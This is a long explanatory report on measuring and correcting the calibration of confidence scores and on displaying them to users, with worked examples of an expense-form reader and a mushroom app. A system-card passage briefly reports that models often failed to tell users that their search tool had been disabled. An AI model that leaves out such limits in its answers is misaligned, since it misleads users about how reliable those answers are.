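One method for measuring miscalibration estimates δ, the chance that the model is right minus its confidence. δ is negative where the model is overconfident. Nobody can observe the chance for a single input, so the method estimates δ from similar inputs. For each labelled case, it takes 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, subtracts the confidence, and averages the results over neighboring cases. Deciding which cases are neighbors is difficult, so the method trains a network to arrange the inputs so that these local averages lie as far from zero as possible, which separates overconfident regions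 from underconfident ones. A penalty prevents very small neighborhoods, since the average over a single case would only record whether the model happened to be right.

On made-up data where the true values were known, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with those values. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to 12 base models and four sets of questions, which gave 48 combinations. In 18 of them, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. That region contained 41% of the test cases on average. In other combinations, the model was overconfident almost everywhere, so a single average was less misleading.

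Checking a team's existing categories may not be enough. One of the four sets consists of pairs of chatbot responses that its makers had sorted into "helpful" and "harmless", but those labels did not capture the pattern of errors. The method finds a region but doesn't explain it, so an engineer still has to read the cases and work out what they have in common. The study also left out models with post-training, so it doesn't show how common such regions are in chatbots.

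### How the choice of groups changes the ECE

If the company calculates the ECE separately for printed and handwritten forms and averages the two, it gets 0.10. If it splits the same answers by weekday instead, and both types of form arrive in equal numbers every day, accuracy is about 80% each day and the ECE stays near zero.

Very fine groupings can also mislead, because splitting a group can never lower the ECE and small groups raise it by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 80% confidence. In groups of 1,000 answers, accuracy will differ from 80% by about 1 percentage point on average. In groups of ten, it will differ by about 10 points, so the ECE will be about 0.10, as high as for the expense forms. A report on subgroups therefore needs to include the number of cases in each.

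For *Calibrate*, Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) interviewed four practitioners who regularly examine calibration. All four compared subgroups, mostly by filtering the data by hand and relying on their knowledge of the subject. Most used their software's default number of bins or between 10 and 20, and one worried that a different number might lead to a different conclusion. That worry was reasonable, because changing from eight bins to ten gave a very different diagram for a model trained on breast cancer data. Another model looked well calibrated with equal numbers of cases in each bin, but bins of equal width showed a problem between 0.5 and 0.9.

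The tool they built, also called Calibrate, fits a smooth curve to the right and wrong answers instead of sorting them into bins. It shows the distribution of scores below the curve, so an engineer can see where the curve is based on little data. A single curve for all the expense forms would still show 80% accuracy at 80% confidence, so the tool also lets engineers select part of the data, such as one type of form, and draw a separate curve for it.

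When the practitioners found a miscalibrated subgroup, many preferred to give the model new information about that subgroup rather than correct the model's scores. One practitioner sometimes built a separate model for the subgroup. These fixes take more work than correcting scores, but they can reduce the number of errors as well as the miscalibration.

### Temperature scaling

The best-known correction for confidence scores is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2017. It divides every raw output by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax:

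score of class k = e^(z_k/T) ÷ (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)).

A temperature above 1 lowers the top score. An underconfident network such as ConvNeXt needs a temperature below 1, which raises the score. Engineers pick the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples not used in training, and they leave the network unchanged.

The network in the earlier log loss example gave raw outputs of 10, 5 and 0 for every new image. It classified three out of four images correctly and ranked the correct class second on the rest.

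| Temperature | Top score | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3.3 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The best temperature is about 3.3, which reduces the gap between the top score and the 75% accuracy from 24 points to 4. Some gap remains because the same temperature also has to fit the scores of the other two classes.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers. The table gives the ECE on new examples, with isotonic regression for comparison. Isotonic regression adjusts the scores using a step function that never decreases as the original score rises, with the steps placed to fit the right and wrong answers as closely as possible.

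| Task | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 110-layer network | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| Bird species | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| ImageNet photographs, 152-layer network | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Topics of news articles | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, two classes | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

More flexible corrections can make calibration or accuracy worse. One that combined all the raw outputs with separate weights raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 0.165 to 0.255, because its many weights overfitted a small labelled set. Isotonic regression can change which class has the highest score, which can make a classifier less accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, an October 2026 guide to fast models other than large language models, still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most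 effective method of its kind.

(Chatbots have a setting that is also called temperature. It uses the same formula but controls how randomly the model picks each token, so changing it can change the answer.)

### What temperature scaling cannot correct

Temperature scaling keeps the raw outputs in the same order, so the classifier picks the same class and makes the same errors. If there are only two classes, discrimination doesn't change either.

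Temperature scaling also fails to correct overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out on average. The average confidence on the expense forms already matches the overall accuracy, so the best temperature is about 1 and both 10-point gaps remain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration but often worsened it on inputs where the model had been well calibrated. Their own method, which adjusts each score by the estimated error for similar inputs, reduced both overconfidence and underconfidence without worsening calibration where it was already good. A company that knows which forms are handwritten could more simply choose a separate temperature for each type.

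A corrected model can also lose its calibration when conditions change, as the rain model did in a drier climate. Suppose the network in the temperature table starts receiving images from a worse camera and is right on only half of them, while its raw outputs stay the same. Its corrected score is still 0.79, which is now 29 points too high. The engineers need new labelled images to notice this, because the scores haven't changed.

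Correcting the scores can also break a rule that depends on them. If the company sends a person every image that scores below 0.9, it sends none before the correction and all afterwards. Google PAIR gives the example of squaring every score, which leaves the decisions unchanged only if the threshold is squared too. A team that recalibrates a model has to reset its thresholds at the same time.

### When to pass a case to a person

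A team can set a referral threshold by counting errors in labelled cases, even if the scores are not calibrated. Suppose a newer version of the form reader gives a range of scores and misreads 100 of 1,000 labelled forms. The table shows what would happen at different thresholds if reviewers corrected every error that reached them.

| Refer forms that score below | Forms referred | Errors caught | Errors among the remaining forms |
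|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | 0 | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 75 of 950 (7.9%) |
| 80% | 150 | 55 | 45 of 850 (5.3%) |
| 90% | 300 | 75 | 25 of 700 (3.6%) |
| 95% | 500 | 88 | 12 of 500 (2.4%) |

Each increase in the threshold catches fewer errors per additional review. Raising it from 60% to 80% takes 100 more reviews and catches 30 more errors, or about three reviews per error. Going from 90% to 95% takes about 15 reviews per error, which is worthwhile only if an error costs the company more than 15 times as much as a review. Real reviewers will miss some errors, particularly if they see the model's answer and go along with it, as radiologists often did with wrong suggestions. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, going from 90% to 95% takes about 19 reviews per error caught.

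The 12 errors that score 95% or higher are the confident errors, and no threshold in the table catches them. To find out how common such errors are in use, the company has to check a random sample of the forms it does not refer.

A single threshold of 95% leaves a much higher risk of error in handwritten forms than in printed ones. Of the 1,000 forms, 700 are printed and 300 are handwritten. Among those that scored at least 95%, the model misread 5 of the 435 printed forms, or about 1%, and 7 of the 65 handwritten ones, or about 11%. If the company instead sends every handwritten form for review, along with printed forms that score below 80%, it reviews 355 forms and catches 85 errors. That is 145 fewer reviews than with the single threshold, but three more missed errors.

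A threshold that looks best on one set of forms probably does so partly by chance. The team should therefore choose the threshold using one labelled set and count the errors again on another.

### What system cards disclose

A team that buys a model instead of building one depends on what the model's maker publishes. A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose and measured performance. System cards are longer reports that AI companies release with new models, and they also cover safety tests.

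OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a short section on hallucinations. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, then measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

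This choice of cases can also favor a new model. If two models are equally good but make different mistakes, the second will look better on a collection of the first one's errors. The section does not identify the earlier models, so readers can't judge how much this affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting responses with any error treats one wrong date the same as ten invented claims, and makes longer answers more likely to fail. The card adjusts its health scores for length but mentions no adjustment for hallucinations.

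The omissions matter more to someone designing a product. The section on hallucinations has no calibration results. It does not report how often the model declined to answer, how many right answers it withheld, or whether it hedged when it was wrong, and it does not break down results by subject or language. A designer can learn that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer errors than its predecessor, but not which answers a person should check. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include calibration results, comparing the model before and after post-training.

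The card also describes a test more relevant to confident errors. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search, disabled the search tool, and checked whether their final messages mentioned that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That ratio is consistent with rates of 50% and 5% or 1% and 0.1%, so designers need the actual rates to estimate how many users the problem would affect.

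Judging by *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's documents use "calibration" differently, to mean expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. That is a sensible goal for a chatbot, but a model could meet it even if the answers it gives with 80% confidence aren't right 80% of the time. According to the summary, the card includes separate tests for hallucinations about facts and hallucinations about the input, which is useful because they call for different checks.

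A card must also specify which product its results describe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of one model, and the Fable version has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If testers counted blocked requests as abstentions, the model would seem more cautious in the Fable configuration. Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda and updates to the GPT-6 cards from autumn 2026, so a threshold chosen for the September model may not suit a later one.

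### A specimen report

A report on the invented form reader could fit on one page and still give a designer enough to act on:

> **Form reader, version 4: test of 2 November 2026**
>
> We tested the model on 1,000 labelled forms from the past three months, 700 printed and 300 handwritten, none of which were in its training data. It read 900 correctly, and the average confidence score it computed was also 90%. But the score was about 3 points too low for printed forms and 7 points too high for handwritten ones, so we should not show it to staff as the chance that an answer is right. Among the 65 handwritten forms that scored 95% or more, 7 were wrong. We recommend sending reviewers every handwritten form and every printed form that scores below 80%. In the test, this rule referred 355 forms, including 85 of the 100 that the model misread. The model misread 15 of the other 645 (2.3%), and allowing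 for chance, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. We chose the rule using these same forms, so we will repeat the count on 1,000 new ones before launch. The test had no forms in other currencies and no pages that were not expense forms. The model may give those a high score too, so the upload page should ask users to confirm the currency and the type of document. After launch, we recommend checking 100 unreviewed forms a week, chosen at random. Two or three errors would be normal. If there are six or more, or if the scanner, the form or the model changes, all forms should go to reviewers until we have repeated the test.

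## What design guidelines recommend and how well the evidence supports them

A team can use a test report like the one for the form reader to judge how far to trust a model's scores, but it still has to decide what users will see. Google, Microsoft and Apple publish advice on this for designers. Each issued its first version in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

### What the three companies advise

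Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the company's People + AI Guidebook, recommends showing a model's confidence only if research with users confirms that it improves their decisions. Few people would know what to do differently at 85.8% confidence than at 87%, and a misleadingly high figure may lead them to accept a result blindly.

For teams that do show confidence, the chapter describes four forms: categories (such as high, medium and low), a list of the most likely answers, a percentage, or a graphic such as error bars. It describes percentages as risky because a novice may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. Each category should come with a clear action for the user.

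Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* collects 18 guidelines with examples. Guideline 2 is to make clear how well the system performs its tasks, for instance by using wording only as precise as its performance, publishing performance information, and alerting users when performance is likely to be low. Guideline 10 covers doubt about what the user wants. Microsoft suggests that the system ask what the user means before acting, or fall back on another strategy. Guideline 10 doesn't help when the request is clear but the answer is wrong.

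Apple advises designers to translate confidence into ideas that people already understand. For example, "Because you listen to pop music" is a more useful label for a new song than "97% match" because it gives the listener a reason. If no such reason is available, designers can rank the results or use categories. AI Open Guidelines, a compilation of company advice, lists further headings from Apple's guidance. These advise designers to find out what their confidence values mean before presenting them, and to show numbers where people expect statistics. They also recommend generally leaving out low-confidence results, but only if designers know that confidence corresponds to quality.

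| | Google | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to show confidence | If user research confirms that it improves decisions | Always make clear how well the system performs | Once the team knows what the values mean |
| In what form | Whichever suits the action it should inform | Wording as precise as the performance allows | A familiar reason, a ranking or categories, with numbers where people expect them |
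| When the system is unsure | Offer several answers | Ask first, fall back on another strategy, or alert the user | Change how the results appear, or leave them out |

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind this advice. Google PAIR draws on dozens of internal user studies whose details are proprietary, and Apple's guidance cites no research. Microsoft's researchers had 49 designers apply Microsoft's guidelines to 20 products. This tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, but not whether following them helps users make better decisions.

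Google's suggestions for user research have a related weakness. The sample questions cover how much people trust a recommendation, what would increase their trust and how satisfied they are with an explanation. A display that made every wrong answer more believable could score well on all of these questions. To find out whether a display improves decisions, a team has to count how many right answers and how many wrong answers people accept.

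### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

A chatbot writes its own hedges, so how it hedges depends on its training as well as on interface design. OpenAI describes the behavior it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, which is organized around five values, on 29 October 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

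The new version also covers doubt about what to do. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask if something is unclear, sensitive or costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. OpenAI (2025) already had a similar rule for tools, under which a model that was unsure whether it could trust a tool should ask for permission or avoid using it.

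*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports another new principle, that the model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident. OpenAI gives this as a reason for the model to accept human correction and shutdown. The principle doesn't cover how the model should word an uncertain answer.

The February 2025 version was more specific about answers, ranking five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This puts declining to answer above being wrong, which accuracy scoring doesn't do. But the ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because point values that fit it can imply different thresholds. Suppose the first four outcomes are worth 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 points. If a confident wrong answer is worth −2 points, the model should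 hedge when its chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. If it is worth −10 points, the upper limit rises to 95%.

OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. That could be a problem for hedges, because in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people's preferences were a poor guide to how displays affected them. The Spec does provide some protection, since under it the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

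Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the spec's new examples for having obvious answers. Such examples don't guide the model or the reader on harder cases, such as when a user asks for a one-word answer about a drug dose and the model has a 70% chance of being right.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have. It calls for Claude to be calibrated, to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also treats unnecessary warnings and caveats as a fault. This is closer to calibration in the technical sense, because a model that hedged every answer would also fail. But the constitution sets no numerical standard, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular model is calibrated well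 enough.

Neither document is evidence of how models behave. Constantin notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Tao and colleagues found that an instruction to hedge when unsure made Claude Sonnet 4's wording much more informative but had little effect on GPT-5's. Both models are older than these documents, and the comparison needs to be repeated with current models.

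### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and some medical devices. Three of its articles are relevant to confident errors.

Article 13 requires providers to tell the organizations that use a system how to interpret its output. Their instructions must include the accuracy users can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe the system's performance for particular groups of people.

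Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and repeats the requirement that the instructions state that level and the metrics used to measure it.

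None of these articles mentions calibration. The maker of a high-risk version of the form reader could report 90% accuracy and note that handwriting lowers it, without disclosing that 11% of the highest-scoring handwritten forms were wrong. That omission might still breach the general duty to help people interpret the output, but the text is unclear on this.

The duty concerning automation bias also requires less than it may seem to, because awareness doesn't reliably prevent overreliance. Flawed advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. A provider could therefore warn users about automation bias without doing much to reduce it.

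Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles would start to apply on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for those that are part of products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Providers can find the date that applies to their system in the current consolidated text.

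### Showing confidence only if it changes a decision

The logic behind this recommendation is sound. Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and always catches an error, while acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%, so the user should check any answer with a calibrated confidence below about 92%. Showing 87% instead of 85.8% wouldn't change the user's decision, but showing 94% instead of 90% would.

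Experiments indirectly support showing a model's confidence only when it could change a user's decision. Seeing the model's confidence did not make people more accurate in a study by Zhang and colleagues, and high confidence made even wrong answers slightly more believable in one by Warren and colleagues. These results give little reason to display confidence by default. But nobody seems to have compared a product that shows confidence selectively with one that always shows it.

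The rule also requires designers to know what decision the user is making. People may use a navigation app's arrival time to plan a commute or to catch a flight, and Google PAIR suggests explaining the app's limits only for the flight. A general chatbot rarely has information about what someone will do with an answer unless it prompts them for it.

### Using categories instead of percentages

The evidence for this preference is weak. Warren and colleagues found confusion about percentages, which supports Google's warning. Percentages also produced lower trust, but that is a disadvantage only if people should have trusted the answers more. The experiment found no sign that labels helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

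People also interpret words differently, using "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. Categories discard information too. If "high" covers everything above 90%, it includes both answers with a 9% chance of being wrong and answers with a 0.1% chance. That difference would matter for an answer about a drug dose, though it may not for one about a song.

Google's advice to attach an action to each category might solve both problems. "Check the dose with a pharmacist" is clear even to someone who doesn't know where the cut-off is. But none of the experiments described so far compared labels with and without an action.

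The case for percentages is stronger where people are used to them and can compare them with results, as with rain forecasts. Graphics can also help. Google's chapter cites a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which graphics showing the range of possible arrival times improved people's decisions about when to catch a bus.

The chapter suggests, for example, that a plant app could tell users that it "categorizes images with 80% confidence on average". That percentage could easily mislead users, because the statement could be true of an app that is right only 60% of the time.

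### Offering alternatives

This recommendation has the best experimental support. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people were more accurate with lists that grew with the model's uncertainty than with lists of three. This suggests that the number of alternatives should vary from one answer to the next, which is a reason to modify Google's advice to find the right number through user testing.

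A list of possible answers helps only if the right answer is on it and the user can recognize it. Google PAIR gives the example "This photo might be of New York, Tokyo, or Los Angeles". The person who took the photo will know which city is right, but someone who photographs an unfamiliar plant and gets three Latin names may be no better off. The trial used only familiar subjects, so it doesn't show whether lists help with unfamiliar ones.

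### Pointing to evidence the user can check

Experiments support this recommendation if the evidence comes from outside the model. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who could search the web but saw no AI answers did better than those who saw plain AI answers, half of which were wrong.

Explanations written by the model are less promising. Google PAIR suggests wording such as "This plant is most likely poison oak because it has XYZ features". This could draw the user's attention to those features, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive, as longer explanations did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

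The same caution applies to Apple's preference for giving users reasons rather than numbers. "Because you listen to pop music" accurately explains why a song appeared, and the listener can judge the song within seconds. A reason for a medical answer may sound just as natural, but the user has no comparable way to test it.

Links have to lead to useful sources too, and sourcing faults were the most common serious problem in the chatbots' news answers. Google also suggests showing users the training pictures most similar to their photo so they can compare them. This might work for plants, but the experiments covered here did not test it.

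### Abstaining when the stakes are high

No experiment on displays tested this recommendation directly. Its main support is the rough estimate, based on Kim and colleagues' results, that giving no answer is better when the model's chance of being right is below about 53%. Higher stakes would raise that threshold.

Abstention also depends on how well the model can detect its own errors, so Apple's condition that confidence must correspond to quality is essential. The open models that Moon tested often withheld correct answers, and the stated threshold had little effect on them. Telling a model to decline risky questions may therefore not work as intended.

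Google recommends that a product leave a task entirely to the person after an error with a high-risk outcome. This is easier to implement than having the model abstain when its confidence is low, because the designer can decide in advance which tasks to exclude. The drawback is that the product no longer helps with the questions that worry people most.

Google PAIR suggests that admitting doubt may help a product keep its users over time, because people who don't trust a product too much are less likely to be disappointed. Companies may fear that it will drive users away instead. The results of the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues fit PAIR's view, but the players could not switch to a rival product that never admitted doubt.

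### Redesigning a mushroom app

Suppose an invented app can name 300 species of mushroom. A hiker photographs a destroying angel, a deadly white mushroom that isn't one of the 300. The app displays this:

> **Field mushroom**
>
> 97% match
>
> Edible

Like the digit classifier's score for a shoe, the 97% only compares the listed categories with one another. If the list had included the destroying angel, with an equally high raw output, each of the two would have scored 49%. A better screen might read:

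> **This app can't tell you whether a mushroom is safe to eat.**
>
> Of the 300 species it can name, your photo looks most like a field mushroom. But thousands of others exist, including the destroying angel, which is deadly and can look very similar.
>
> White gills or a cup around the base of the stem are danger signs. The cup may be underground. A mushroom with neither can still be poisonous.
>
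> To find out what it is, show the whole mushroom to an expert. **Find an identification group**
>
> Has someone eaten it? **Call a poison center now, even if they feel well**

The most important change is that the app no longer calls any mushroom edible. Suppose a forager accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake. To show with 95% confidence that the app meets this standard, its developers would need to test it on about three million photos with no fatal errors. That test isn't realistic, so no score the app could display would justify eating the mushroom. Under Google's rule, the app should remove the percentage because it shouldn't change the forager's decision.

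The new description, "Of the 300 species it can name", limits the claim to what the score measures, and the hiker still gets a name to look up. But people might not understand the limitation, and some might remember only "field mushroom". Testing might show that leaving out the name is safer.

The screen also describes a specific gap instead of warning that the app can make mistakes. Google PAIR recommends this for a running app, which should tell users that its evening routes don't account for street lights. General warnings have had weak effects, and the evidence for specific ones is limited but more encouraging.

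The dangerous look-alike would come from a list that mushroom experts write for each species, because the model can't supply it. The model's three likeliest answers would include only species it can name, and a conformal list might contain only the field mushroom. The developers should also add the destroying angel to the model's categories, which would probably help more than any change to the screen, although they can't add every species.

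The screen deliberately lists only danger signs, which give the hiker a reason to reject the mushroom but not to eat it. If it listed the signs of a true field mushroom, people might use them to confirm the app's mistake. Listing only danger signs still carries some risk, because a hiker who finds no white gills may feel reassured.

The expert can examine the smell, the spores and the base of the stem, which provides evidence that doesn't come from the model. The link matters because advice to consult an expert is easy to ignore if finding one takes effort. Projects by IF, a design studio, warns that confidence displays can inappropriately shift responsibility and risk to users. The new screen would do the same if the company kept advertising the app as a guide to edible mushrooms.

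The instruction to call a poison center is there because mistakes with mushrooms are hard to undo. Apple recommends letting people correct a result so they can succeed even when the system is wrong. That helps with a bad song recommendation, which a listener can skip, but a correction may come too late for someone who has eaten a destroying angel, because they may feel well for many hours while the poison damages the liver.

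### What wording cannot repair

The new screen is the same for every score. The developers might prefer to show a strong warning only when the app is likely to be wrong, but they would need a way to identify those cases.

Suppose people submit 1,000 photos, 900 of listed species and 100 of unlisted ones. In both groups, 60% of the photos score 97% or more. The developers consider adding a separate detector for unlisted species, which flags 70 of the unlisted photos and 90 of the listed ones.

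| Photos | Listed species | Unlisted species | Share that are unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 97% or more | 540 | 60 | 10% |
| Score below 97% | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 70 | 44% |
| Not flagged | 810 | 30 | 3.6% |

The score provides no information about whether a species is on the list. If the app writes "probably" below 97% and "certainly" above it, 10% of the photos behind each word will show unlisted species. More generally, for any wording w,

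share unlisted given w = overall share unlisted × P(w | unlisted) ÷ P(w).

If the wording depends only on the score, and every score is equally common in both groups, then P(w | unlisted) equals P(w). The two cancel, so the share stays at 10% whatever words and cut-offs the designers choose, even if they replace percentages with colors, categories or first-person hedges. The designers can make people more cautious about every photo, but they can't direct that caution to the unlisted ones.

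Of the photos the detector flags, 44% would show unlisted species, so a message such as "This may be a species the app doesn't know" would be worth showing. But the detector would miss 30 unlisted mushrooms, about one in every 28 unflagged photos. That many misses might be acceptable in an app for naming mushrooms out of curiosity, but it is far too many for the app to tell anyone that a mushroom is edible.
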